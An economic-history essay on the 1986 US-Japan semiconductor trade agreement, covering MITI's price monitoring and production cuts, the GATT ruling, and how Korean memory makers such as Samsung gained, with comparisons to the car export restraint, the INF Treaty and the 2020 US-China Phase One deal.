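The third provision responded to the Section 301 petition. The public text committed Japan to urging its companies to buy more foreign chips but gave no figure. Clayton Yeutter, the US trade representative, had asked for 20 per cent at a meeting in Tokyo in May. In a secret letter, Japan recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' sales would grow to slightly above 20 per cent of the Japanese market in five years. Japan considered that this "can be realized", but added that the result would depend on competition and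 on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments.

No law in either country required Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. MITI wrote to the large chip users, met the ten biggest in March and May 1987, surveyed what they bought and set up a centre to help foreign sellers. Because the letter on market share was secret, Japan could deny having promised a share, while the United States held Japan to a promise that American officials could not show in public. Yeutter's office withheld the letter even from other American agencies, although the *Financial Times* had published part of it before the deal was concluded.

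The target counted sales by any foreign company, so a Korean chip sold in Japan would have counted as much as an American one. Japan told GATT that it had never promised preferential access to any country.

### Turning a price target into production cuts

MITI had no legal power to fix export prices or order companies to make fewer chips, and Japanese antitrust law forbade the companies to agree on output among themselves. But chip exporters already needed export licences from MITI under COCOM, the arrangement by which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. From November 1986, MITI used the licence applications to check prices as well.

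Some exporters responded by splitting orders into parcels too small to need a licence. In January 1987 MITI lowered the licensing threshold from ¥1 million to ¥50,000. The number of applications almost doubled, and some approvals took months. MITI insisted that it had never refused a licence because of a price, but Irwin notes that companies that did not cooperate could face delays. Companies also had to report their export prices, and failing to report or reporting falsely could bring up to six months in prison or a fine of ¥200,000.

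MITI also used a quarterly forecast to influence production. It surveyed chipmakers and their large customers, published an estimate of supply and demand, and let the makers know that it expected them to produce accordingly. Japan's government later told a GATT panel that it had tightened the forecast because higher prices in the United States had reduced exports there, so chips piled up in Japan and their price fell. Brokers bought them cheaply and resold them in third countries, where American buyers were already looking for bargains, and those sales looked like dumping. MITI concluded that raising prices abroad required cutting chip production.

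In February 1987 the Japanese government told companies to cut output. Irwin puts the reduction at 10 per cent. A paper that Japan sent to Washington that April described much larger cuts, with guidance to produce 23 per cent less in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986, and 32 per cent less in the second. Japan wrote the paper to avoid sanctions, so it had a strong reason to emphasise its efforts.

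The companies resisted for reasons similar to those in the cartel models. Each would do best if the others cut output and it did not. They had large stocks to clear and customers and market share to protect, and a company that made fewer chips learned more slowly how to make them cheaply. They had little loyalty to the deal, since their trade association felt that MITI had abandoned them in the negotiations. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative. Japan's delegation later conceded that the mechanism would have collapsed if manufacturers had pursued their own profits and ignored MITI. It also said that monitoring helped calm each company's suspicion that the others were cheating.

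American chipmakers had wanted higher prices, but when MITI cut production, they accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages. Prestowitz thought the cuts followed logically from the agreement, and found it ironic that American free-traders had asked Japan to organize a cartel.

### The tariffs of April 1987

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in October 1986 that dumping in third countries was continuing, and asked for retaliation. At the end of January 1987 Washington gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. The foreign share of Japan's chip market had risen only from 8.5 per cent in the second quarter of 1986 to 8.6 per cent in the second half of the year. The Commerce Department found that Japanese DRAMs were selling in third countries at an average of 59 per cent of fair value. The Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of one Japanese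 company, Oki, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the American price floor, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 to urge the administration to force compliance.

On 17 April President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. They chose products of the companies that made the chips, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, and mostly ones that Americans could easily buy from other suppliers. They exempted chips because a tariff on them would have hurt American computer makers. The United States had not retaliated against Japan in this way since the war.

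The tariffs gave MITI a new argument, because companies could now see what ignoring the ministry would cost them. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were privately pleased. Washington lifted $51 million of the sanctions for dumping in June and the remaining $84 million in November, when it judged that dumping in third countries had stopped. The $165 million in sanctions over market access stayed in place.

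It is harder to say how much of the change came from the tariffs. Contract prices in Europe, as American officials reported them to GATT, suggest that the tariffs had an effect. A 256K DRAM cost $1.90 from early February to early April 1987, $2.15 three days after the tariffs took effect and $2.50 by mid-June. But MITI had ordered its production cuts before the tariffs, and by mid-1987 American demand for DRAMs had risen by about 30 per cent, according to Bartl, which would have raised prices anyway. Japan's own figures for export prices to Europe, in yen, show no upward trend between September 1986 and August 1987. The yen was rising against the dollar, so a constant yen price meant a rising dollar price.

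### Europe's complaint and the GATT ruling

The European Community made few chips but had a large electronics industry that needed them. In its February 1987 complaint, circulated as GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1987), it called parts of the agreement an "unacceptable interference" in the trade and production of countries that had not signed it. It stressed that the two signatories dominated world chip output.

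Thirteen other parties, including South Korea, reserved the right to address the panel. The panel set out the arguments of five of them, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore, which all complained as buyers. Singapore said that DRAM prices there had risen by half, from $1.80 to $2.70. Hong Kong said that late deliveries from Japan had forced its companies to switch to other suppliers, often at higher prices.

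The panel's report, GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), based its decision on Article XI of the General Agreement, which forbids governments to restrict imports or exports by any means except duties, taxes or other charges, "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". GATT members had accepted in an earlier case that a minimum import price was a restriction, and the panel saw no reason to treat a minimum export price differently.

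Japan's main defence was that it had only made requests, which companies were free to ignore. The panel answered that Article XI covers "measures" and does not mention laws. It held that a non-binding request counts as a measure if there are reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to comply, and if the restriction depends essentially on government action.

Japan's policy met both conditions. The companies knew that their government had made a commitment to Washington and that MITI had the data to identify anyone selling below cost. Many had gone on producing and selling as before between September 1986 and January 1987, which showed what they would do without further pressure. The panel concluded that MITI's system differed from formal export control in "form rather than substance". It ruled that Japan had broken Article XI, and that licence delays of up to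 three months were a second breach. Japan had argued that preventing dumping was in the spirit of the treaty, but the panel found nothing in the article on dumping that excused an export restriction.

The Community lost its claim about the 20 per cent target. The panel found no evidence that Japan had favoured American chips, and noted that sales from other foreign sources had grown faster than American ones. It made no finding against the United States, which had asked for the monitoring but was not the defendant.

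Japan had already separated price checks from export licensing in November 1987. After the ruling it announced that it would stop monitoring sales in third countries, and from 1989 MITI intervened less in the DRAM market. But prices did not fall back to the American price floors. Irwin reports evidence that Japanese firms had learned from the production controls to limit competition among themselves without MITI's help.

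### Europe sets its own floor

While the Community was complaining that Japan had raised chip prices in Europe, it was also investigating Japanese firms for selling chips there too cheaply. American officials pointed out the contradiction to the panel. The Community's partial answer was that only the importing country could weigh the benefit of cheap chips to its computer makers against the harm to its chipmakers, so only that country should decide whether to act.

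In 1989 the European Community reached an arrangement with Japan under which Japanese companies agreed not to sell DRAMs from Japan in Europe below a floor price, set at average production cost plus a profit of 9.5 per cent. Its final regulation followed in July 1990. The investigation found dumping margins of 8.5 to 206 per cent, which Bartl takes as a sign that Japanese firms had dumped in Europe. European computer makers argued that the dumping had ended long before.

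### What the 1991 renegotiation dropped

By 1989 American chip buyers had organized. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project, whose first task was to oppose the price floors. The trade representative's office told the chipmakers and computer makers to settle their disagreement themselves. In October 1990 the two industries jointly proposed ending the floors and keeping the market-share target.

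The new agreement of June 1991 largely followed that proposal. The Commerce Department stopped setting quarterly price floors. Japanese companies would keep their cost records and hand them over within 14 days if an American firm filed a dumping complaint. The 20 per cent market-share target moved from the secret letter into the public text, with a new deadline at the end of 1992, and both governments declared that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In exchange, the United States lifted the last $165 million of sanctions. The foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 per cent in the fourth quarter of 1992. Of the three original provisions, only the market-share target lasted, although it had the least legal force, as Irwin recounts in the chapter *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996).

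### Whom the agreement bound

The two governments wrote that nothing in the agreement was "intended to undermine the interest of third countries", and they did not ask those countries to do anything. The table shows the limits that applied to a company selling a 256K DRAM in 1987.

| Seller | Selling in the United States | Selling in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm exporting from Japan | Quarterly price floor | MITI's monitoring and production cuts |
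| Japanese firm with a plant abroad | No floor on chips made there | No monitoring of chips made there |
| American firm with a plant at home | None | None |
| South Korean firm | None | None |

South Korea and Taiwan were among MITI's 16 monitored markets, so a Japanese company faced pressure over the price of a chip it sold in Seoul, while a Korean company could sell a similar chip in Seoul, Singapore or California at any price. The Korean company also benefited in California because the United States had abolished most of its chip tariffs in 1985 for all its trading partners, including South Korea, which at the time charged 30 per cent on imported chips.

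Both signatories had also promised to avoid policies that encouraged excessive growth in chip-making capacity. South Korea had made no such promise.

Even some Japanese production escaped the price floors. NEC expanded a plant in Scotland to avoid them, and other Japanese firms opened production lines in the United States. Motorola agreed to buy unfinished chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States.

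American antidumping law applied to Korean firms, but nobody used it against their DRAMs until Micron filed a case in April 1992. The Commerce Department's preliminary dumping margin for Samsung was 87 per cent. In January 1993 the Korean government and industry offered a deal modelled on Japan's, in which the companies would monitor their export prices and South Korea would commit to buying more American chips. Micron opposed the offer, and the department did not pursue it. Officials calculated the final margins from the Korean companies' own cost data, and Samsung's was 0.74 per cent.

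## Who gained from the 1986 agreement, and how much of Korea's rise it explains

In 1986, when Japan and the United States signed their agreement, Samsung had 1.4 per cent of the memory chip market. In 1993, the year it received a dumping margin of 0.74 per cent, it was the world's largest maker of memory chips. Companies outside Korea also did well between those years, and most of the early profits went to Japan.

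### The sellers who gained and the buyers who paid

The agreement raised the price of memory, so every DRAM seller gained, and Japanese companies had the most to sell. Irwin reports that market analysts estimated these companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the 1-megabit DRAM alone. They would have earned some of that anyway, since 1988 was a boom year and the chip was new. But MITI's production cuts had kept them from undercutting one another. The profits could pay for research and for plants to make the next chip.

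Texas Instruments and Micron, the only American companies still selling DRAMs, gained too. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The American companies that had left the business did not return. In June 1989 Intel, Hewlett-Packard and four others put up $50,000 each to start a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories. Apple, Sun and other big buyers would not commit to buying its chips, and it collapsed in January 1990.

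American computer makers paid for much of this. According to Irwin, the price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, a stage in the chip's life when its price would normally fall. Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. At Irwin's prices, the 36 chips in a megabyte of memory would have cost only about $47 more, so Flamm was probably assuming a machine with more memory, or the higher prices that buyers without long-term contracts paid. In Japan, long-term contract prices hardly moved. Baldwin points out that the price floor did not apply there, which gave Japanese chip users an advantage over foreign rivals.

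Irwin also cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. The United States therefore had a net loss of about $940 million and gained some 2,300 chip-making jobs. By another rough estimate, computer manufacturing lost one job for each job the agreement saved in DRAMs. Flamm came to a similar view in *Mismanaged Trade*, a 1996 study of the dispute. According to *Flawed Policy*, Jeffrey Hart's review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book found that higher prices cost equipment makers and their customers much more than Japanese chipmakers gained.

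Hufbauer and Elliott's $835 million is a total for all foreign chipmakers. Japanese firms must have taken nearly all of it at first, because they made most of the world's DRAMs and Korean firms made about 3 per cent. But a modest sum could matter a great deal to a company with a market share as small as Samsung's.

### Samsung's decision and its losses

At the start of the 1980s South Korea mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. In 1983, wafer processing, the stage that builds circuits on discs of silicon, still made up only 4.3 per cent of the country's semiconductor production. That February, Samsung's chairman, Lee Byung Chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*, gives several reasons. Samsung needed chips for its televisions and other consumer electronics, and those from Japan often arrived late.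 Lee also wanted a new business that could grow. DRAMs had a larger market than other kinds of memory, and their design was simple enough that success depended mainly on manufacturing. Japanese companies had also shown that a latecomer could catch up.

Samsung licensed the designs of the 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron, which later filed dumping cases against Japanese and Korean makers. It also set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley to develop products for mass production in Korea. Samsung had a working 64K chip by November 1983 and was exporting the chip to the United States by the autumn of 1984. A 256K chip followed at the end of 1984, again with Micron's help, and in 1985 Samsung developed a 1-megabit chip itself.

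Hyundai, which built cars and ships and had no experience in electronics, started in the same year and did much worse. It tried to avoid competing with Japanese firms by making static memory (SRAM), which is faster than DRAM but harder to produce, and too few of the chips worked. In 1985 it switched to DRAMs with designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but fewer than 30 per cent of its 256K chips worked. Goldstar, now LG, was more cautious and concentrated on other kinds of chip.

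DRAM prices collapsed within months of Samsung's first exports, and by the end of 1986 its chip business had lost about 200 billion won, or roughly $250 million. In 1984 and 1985 Samsung invested three times its chip sales. Hyundai had no chip sales in its first two years in the business, and in 1986 its sales were a tenth of what it had invested.

American companies left the DRAM business in the same slump. Samsung and Hyundai stayed because each was part of a chaebol, a large family-controlled conglomerate whose businesses could support one another. Samsung's telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses funded its chip business, and the head of Hyundai had reportedly planned for five years of losses.

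The Korean state gave little direct help at this stage. Mushkudiani (2000) notes in *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* that the government planned a promotion fund for electronics in 1969 but did not create it until 1979. The state's main contribution was indirect. In the 1970s it had lent the chaebol money at interest rates below inflation to build steelworks, shipyards and chemical plants, and required them to export. By the early 1980s the ten largest chaebol produced a fifth of the country's industrial output, so they could afford to lose money on chips for years. After 1980 a new military government wanted to intervene less in industry and also feared American trade complaints. Officials persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 256K chip.

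### The shortage and what Korean firms did with the money

Chip prices began to rise in 1987. Japanese companies were making fewer 256K chips just as American computer makers wanted more, and Samsung had factories ready. A study cited by Kim found that Samsung, after reaching a "very risky point" financially, recovered five years of investment within one year. Samsung began mass production of the 1-megabit chip in 1987 and sold large numbers abroad from 1988. Hyundai made its first profit that year.

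Part of Hyundai's recovery came from Texas Instruments, which paid it to make 256K DRAMs between 1986 and 1991, the years of the first agreement. The work taught Hyundai how to run a DRAM line properly. Chips that Texas Instruments shipped to the United States from its Japanese subsidiary were subject to a price floor, while chips from Korea were not. Kim does not say that this was why Texas Instruments went to Hyundai, but it would have been a good reason.

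American buyers wanted a supplier outside Japan. In 1987 the engineer Chin Dae-Je left IBM's chip laboratory to work for Samsung. To his surprise, he recalled in the Los Angeles Times article *A New Force in Chip Wars*, IBM gave him a bonus of two months' pay: "They told me they wanted a strong competitor to break the Japanese monopoly." In 1988 about 70 per cent of Korean semiconductor exports went to foreign companies that sold the chips under their own names.

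The chaebol reinvested the profits in chips. Goldstar, having watched Samsung's success in 1987 and 1988, entered the DRAM market in 1989 with technology licensed from Hitachi. The state joined in with a project to develop the 4-megabit chip, which began in August 1986 with about $50 million from public bodies and $47 million from the three companies. The companies refused to do the research together, but each had people on the committees that judged the others' progress, and Hyundai and Goldstar learned a good deal about Samsung's work from them. Kim thinks Samsung would have developed the chip without the project, but later. Samsung was about six months behind the leaders and began mass production at the end of 1989. Chin's team finished the next chip, the 16-megabit, ahead of its Japanese competitors.

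Samsung expected to invest about $1.3 billion in chip production in 1992, nearly as much as its total chip sales of $1.4 billion the previous year. It clearly turned profit into technical capability, but that capability was narrow. In 1993 memory made up 84.7 per cent of Korea's chip production, compared with 27.5 per cent of world demand, and Korean firms sold hardly any microprocessors. In 1994 they still imported 91 per cent of their production equipment.

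The leaders also kept some control over the newcomers through patents and licences. Samsung paid 12.5 per cent of its semiconductor sales in royalties in 1989, which fell to 6.7 per cent by 1991. Hitachi refused to share its 16-megabit technology with Goldstar because it already had an agreement to exchange technology with Texas Instruments.

### How quickly Korea's share grew

The available figures measure different things. Kim gives Samsung's share of world sales of all memory chips, while the Los Angeles Times reports national shares of the DRAM market, as counted by the research firm Dataquest. Bown looks at American imports of all semiconductors. The 1996 figure in the table comes from Mushkudiani.

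| Year | Samsung's share of world memory sales | Korea's share of world DRAM sales | Korea's share of US chip imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | almost zero | | |
| 1986 | 1.4% | | |
| 1987 | | 3% | |
| 1988 | 5.6% | | about 8% |
| 1989 | | | about 15% |
| 1991 | | nearly 19% | |
| 1993 | 10.2% | | |
| 1996 | | about 40% | |

The jump in the last column, from 8 to 15 per cent in one year, may overstate how quickly Korea was taking Japan's place. The United States replaced its system for classifying imports between 1988 and 1989, and Bown warns that the old and new categories do not match well, so some of the jump may come from the new categories. The other two columns do not depend on customs codes, and they show steady growth over several years.

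According to Dataquest, Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from nearly 80 per cent to 57 per cent between 1987 and 1991. Korea gained about 16 of the roughly 23 points Japan lost, and American, European and other makers shared the rest.

### What else was pushing Korea forward

Samsung decided to make DRAMs more than three years before the agreement and developed its 1-megabit chip a year before it, so the agreement cannot have brought Korea into the industry. The agreement also did not create the gap that American companies left when they stopped making DRAMs in 1985.

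The yen's rise would have helped Korea even without a trade deal. The yen stood at about 240 to the dollar in September 1985, when the main industrial countries agreed to push the dollar down, and at about 120 by the end of 1987. A chip that cost 480 yen to make therefore went from $2 to $4, before any savings from experience or cheaper imported materials. The Korean won rose by only about an eighth against the dollar between the end of 1985 and the end of 1987. Korean firms lost some of this advantage because much of their production equipment came from Japan and became more expensive.

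The effects of the yen and of the agreement are hard to separate. The price floors were based on Japanese production costs, so a stronger yen also raised the floors in dollars. Without the floors, a Japanese company could have accepted a lower profit, or a loss, to keep its American customers instead of passing on the higher cost.

Neither the yen's rise nor the price floors moved customers to Korea quickly. In 1987, the first full year of the agreement, Japan held nearly 80 per cent of the DRAM market, if anything more than in 1986, and Korea held 3 per cent. Buyers could not switch because the Korean factories did not yet exist or did not yet work well.

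Demand also contributed to the shortage, and Irwin and Kim disagree about how far governments were responsible. Irwin attributes the high prices of 1988 mainly to a surge in orders from computer makers, with MITI's production cuts second. Kim puts more weight on government action, saying that Korea's opening came from the trade conflict and "not from free market forces", but also describes the rise in American demand.

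The evidence on factory building supports both sides. Chipmakers had built the plants that made 1-megabit chips in 1988 two or three years earlier, according to an article the trade publication Tech Monitor ran during the shortage. They were losing money when they built them, so they would probably have built too few even without the agreement. But the production cuts of 1987 also affected Japanese decisions about new capacity. Flamm attributed the large differences in DRAM prices between North America, Europe and Asia mainly to lower investment in Japan, arranged first by MITI and later by the companies themselves.

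Prices of EPROMs, the other kind of memory under the American price floors, did not shoot up in 1988. Irwin's explanation is that Intel and other American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese firms had a much smaller share and less power to raise the price. This suggests that a price floor creates a large opening for outsiders only if the countries that sign also control most of the supply. The comparison with DRAM cannot settle how much demand mattered, because a computer needed far more DRAM than EPROM.

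Chipmakers everywhere outside Japan could also benefit from the high prices, but few used them as Samsung did. American chipmakers could not raise the money for U.S. Memories. Goldstar could have entered the market in 1987 but waited until 1989. Samsung had spent four years losing money to be ready, and this is the best evidence for Kim's argument that the agreement mattered only in combination with the chaebol.

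### How much the agreement explains

Most writers think the agreement helped Korea. Irwin says that higher prices "accelerated" the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, while Bown writes "arguably accelerated". The Los Angeles Times called South Korea a key beneficiary. Tech Monitor argued at the time that the agreement had encouraged new suppliers by making the business profitable again.

Baldwin deals with memory producers as a group, and Flamm's book focuses on American producers and users. Irwin and Kim describe what happened to Korean firms. None of these writers estimates how many chips Korea would have sold without the agreement, so the size of its effect on Korea remains a matter of judgement.

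Suppose, as a rough example, that it cost Samsung $2.00 (an invented figure) to make a 256K chip. At the 1988 price of $3.50, it made $1.50 on each one. If the production cuts caused a third of the $1.30 rise since 1986, the price without them would have been about $3.07 and the profit $1.07. Samsung would then have needed about 17 months to earn what it earned in 12. If the cuts caused two thirds of the rise, the profit would have been only 63 cents and Samsung would have needed about 28 months. High prices might not have lasted that long, in which case Samsung would have entered the 4-megabit generation with debts instead of profits. The example ignores the 1-megabit chip.

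Samsung would probably have carried on without the agreement, because the group had already paid for years of losses, demand was recovering and the yen had doubled in value. It might still have given up, since its finances were in real danger in 1987. Hyundai was weaker, and the price floors may have helped it win its contract with Texas Instruments, so the agreement could have mattered more to its survival.

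Most of Korea's growth also came after the United States had dropped its price floors. Its share of the DRAM market rose by about 16 points between 1987 and 1991, and by about another 21 between 1991 and 1996. The earlier profits helped to pay for the later plants, but Korean firms also profited from strong demand, unrelated to the agreement, for 1-megabit chips from 1991 and 4-megabit chips in 1993. Irwin's word, "accelerated", is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The agreement made Korean firms profitable sooner, when they badly needed the money, and it probably persuaded Goldstar to join them.

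The case that Taiwan gained from the agreement is weaker. Bown includes it among the countries whose entry the shortage may have hastened, and the Taiwanese government decided in 1987 to put $100 million into a new company, TSMC. But TSMC made chips that other companies had designed, and its prospects did not depend on the price of DRAMs. The government had supported chip-making since before the agreement, and had created another manufacturer, UMC, in 1980. Taiwan's chip exports to the United States grew nearly fivefold between 1989 and 1997, reaching 9 per cent of American chip imports six years after the 1986 price floors ended.

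### Trade cases against the newcomers

Once Korean firms were large enough to hurt their competitors, those competitors used the same laws against them that they had used against Japan. The European Community moved first, opening an antidumping case against Korean DRAMs in 1991 at the request of the German company Siemens and Motorola's British subsidiary. Under threat of tariffs, Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar agreed to raise their prices, an arrangement that lasted until 1997. This left South Korea in roughly the position in Europe that Japan had accepted a few years earlier.

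The American case of 1992 ended differently because Micron preferred duties to a deal. The Commerce Department based its preliminary dumping margins on information from Micron. Once it had the Korean companies' own cost data, it cut Samsung's margin to almost nothing and Goldstar's from 52.41 to 4.97 per cent, but raised Hyundai's from 5.99 to 7.19 per cent. In May 1993 the International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have harmed an American industry, split three to three. Under American law a tie counts in favour of the industry, so the duties took effect, but they were too small to hold Korea back. South Korea challenged them at the World Trade Organization in 1997, and the United States removed them in 2000.

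Korea supplied 16 to 18 per cent of American chip imports from 1995 to 2000, its highest share in Bown's figures. In 1997 Micron also filed a case over Taiwanese SRAM chips, and the United States imposed duties of more than 90 per cent that lasted until 2002.

Korean firms faced much stiffer measures after 2000. Hynix, formed from the chip businesses of Hyundai and LG, needed rescuing when the market slumped. Banks owned by the Korean government rescued it, which Micron and other competitors argued was a subsidy. The United States, the European Union and Japan imposed duties on Korean DRAMs and kept them until the late 2000s. Over the same period, the US Justice Department investigated DRAM makers for conspiring to keep prices up. Hynix pleaded guilty and paid $185 million in 2004, and Samsung paid $300 million the next year.

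All of this came too late to reverse Korea's lead in memory. The same two companies make most high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM chips that feed data to AI processors. SK Hynix, formerly Hynix, had about 55 per cent of that market and Samsung 40 per cent, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Memory Serves*.

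## What other two-power agreements did to outsiders

Outsiders have fared very differently under other agreements between two powers. European carmakers earned billions of dollars from Japan's 1981 limit on car exports to the United States. China built up a force of the missiles that a 1987 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having. But a 2020 trade deal between the United States and China threatened to take away Brazilian soybean farmers' biggest customer.

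### Japan's limit on car exports

The oil shocks of the 1970s pushed American drivers towards smaller cars, which foreign companies made better than Detroit did. Atsumi (2017), in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*, writes that more than 200,000 American car workers lost their jobs, and that Americans partly blamed imports from Japan and West Germany. Only Japan agreed to limit its exports. In May 1981 MITI, the ministry that later monitored chip prices, announced that Japanese companies would ship no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States over the following year, down from about 1.82 million in 1980. Economists call this a voluntary export restraint, although Japan accepted it mainly to keep Congress from imposing a quota. MITI raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and kept a limit in place until 1994.

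Japan's restraint on car exports to the United States did not apply to European cars. Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1988), in *Effects on the U.S.-Japan Auto VER on European Prices*, concluded that European companies had raised their American prices by nearly a third. To separate price increases from improvements in the cars, they used hedonic regression, which estimates how much of a car's price reflects features such as its size and power. They also estimated how European companies' supply responded to price, and looked at less formal evidence.

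In 1984 the United States lost $3.4 billion through higher prices for European cars, more than the $2.4 billion it lost through higher prices for Japanese cars. The Japanese figure comes to about $1,300 for each of roughly 1.8 million cars. European companies sold far fewer cars in America, so they must have gained several times as much on each one. Dinopoulos and Kreinin estimate that each American job saved by Japan's export restraint cost $181,000 a year.

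The dollar rose by about a quarter against the German mark between 1981 and 1984, so building a car in Germany became cheaper in dollars. German companies kept the extra profit instead of cutting their American prices to win customers. Some of the price rise probably came from the American recovery after 1982, when buyers had more to spend, though it is hard to be sure how much. Either way, Europe gained mostly profit, and earning it did not require European companies to make cars they could not have made before.

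The restraint may have done more for a newcomer, Hyundai. A company that can ship only a fixed number of cars earns most by shipping expensive ones, so Japanese companies moved towards larger and better-equipped models. This left more room for cheap cars. Hyundai, whose chip business was still losing money, began selling a small car in the United States in 1986 and sold about 169,000 in the first year. Like Samsung with its first DRAMs, it relied on foreign technology, using an engine designed by Mitsubishi.

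France also limited imports of Japanese cars, and outsiders gained sales there. The French "simply bought Italian and German cars" (de Melo and Messerlin, 1988, *Effects of European VERs*). Italy and West Germany were neighbours with big car industries, and their cars entered France tariff-free. When the limit began to restrict sales, in 1984 and 1985, it raised car prices in France by about 9 per cent, cost French buyers around 320 million francs and saved some 300 jobs. De Melo and Messerlin also describe how most members of the European Community sought restraints of their own after Britain negotiated one with Japan in 1976.

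### The missile treaty that did not bind China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Because the treaty limited a capability instead of a price, it is more like some of the proposals for AI than the chip agreement is.

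China benefited immediately from the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union and gave up nothing in return. An earlier proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in Asia, but the final text banned these missiles everywhere, including those within range of Chinese cities.

China was also free to build the kinds of missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had given up. By the Pentagon's counts, it had about 350 short-range ballistic missiles in 2002 and around 1,000 by the end of 2007, most of them facing Taiwan. The INF Treaty would have allowed some of these, because they flew less than 500 kilometres. China also developed longer-range missiles that could reach American bases in Japan and Guam.

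In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles fell within the range banned by the INF Treaty. When a senator asked how many such missiles he had, Harris replied, "I have none, sir" (Fox News, *Adm. Harris*). He also mentioned Iran, another country outside the treaty, which had tested a missile of this kind that January (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty is Outdated*).

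Those figures make the gap look larger than it was, because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, which the United States had plenty of. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the treaty did not stop the armed forces from meeting any current military requirement, because they did not have to hit these targets from the ground.

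The treaty also probably caused little of China's build-up. China wanted missiles that could threaten Taiwan and keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, and it would have wanted them whatever Washington and Moscow had agreed. The Pentagon counted more than 350 Chinese medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, the two classes that fall entirely within the banned range, in its 2020 report on China's military and about 1,800 in its 2024 report. The force therefore grew fastest after the treaty had ended, although better counting may explain part of the increase. The treaty did give China a long period in which neither rival could answer with the same weapon.

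By 2017 Russia was also breaking the treaty. The United States had accused it in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The Obama administration tried to talk Moscow back into compliance, apparently without progress, according to PBS's *Russia deployed banned missile, U.S. general says*. Russia deployed the missile in early 2017. A Carnegie Endowment analysis called this a more serious violation than the tests and found it "very difficult to see how the INF Treaty can be preserved". Russia answered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too.

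The Trump administration had still not decided what to do about the treaty in December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). In October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave, and mentioned both Russia and China. The formal notice in February 2019 cited only Russia's breach, and the treaty ended that August.

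In the Heritage Foundation lecture *The INF Treaty*, Brookes (2019) called the Russian violation "only half of the story" and China the other half. That seems to overstate China's part. The Russian breach gave Washington a legal reason to leave and won the European allies' support. China's missiles could not have done either, since the treaty did not bind China. But China gave American officials a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty. Harris had wanted to renegotiate it instead of leaving. That would have meant persuading China to give up most of its missiles, and China had already ignored a joint American and Russian appeal in 2007 for other countries to join the ban.

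### Phase One and the sales it threatened to divert

The United States and China signed their Phase One trade agreement in January 2020, after two years of raising tariffs on each other. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate. Of this, $77.7 billion was for manufactured goods, $52.4 billion for energy, $37.9 billion for services and $32 billion for farm products. Unlike the agreements on cars and missiles, which limited what countries made or sold, this one committed China to buy more from one particular seller.

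Economists expected other sellers to lose. In *The US–China Trade Deal* (Chowdhry and Felbermayr, 2020), two economists at the Kiel Institute in Germany first estimated what China would have bought from each country in 2021 with no trade war and no deal. They then raised American sales to the level China had promised in the deal and assumed that China's total imports stayed the same, so every extra dollar for the United States had to come from another country's sales.

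Oilseeds, mostly soybeans, show how the calculation works. China bought $12.4 billion of them from the United States in 2017. By 2021, those purchases would have reached about $17.1 billion with normal growth and about $23.8 billion under the deal. Other sellers would have lost the $6.7 billion difference, with Brazil, by far the largest of them, losing $4.95 billion. Across all the goods in the deal, the European Union stood to lose about $11 billion, a sixth of the total. A second paper, *The US–China trade deal and its impact on China's key trading partners* (Chowdhry and Felbermayr, 2020), gives figures for individual countries.

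| Country | Predicted loss of exports to China in 2021 | Goods most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $6.07 billion | Soybeans |
| Germany | $4.36 billion | Aircraft, vehicles |
| Russia | $3.06 billion | Crude oil |
| Japan | $2.61 billion | Industrial machinery |
| Australia | $2.56 billion | Coal, natural gas |
| South Korea | $1.87 billion | Manufactured goods |

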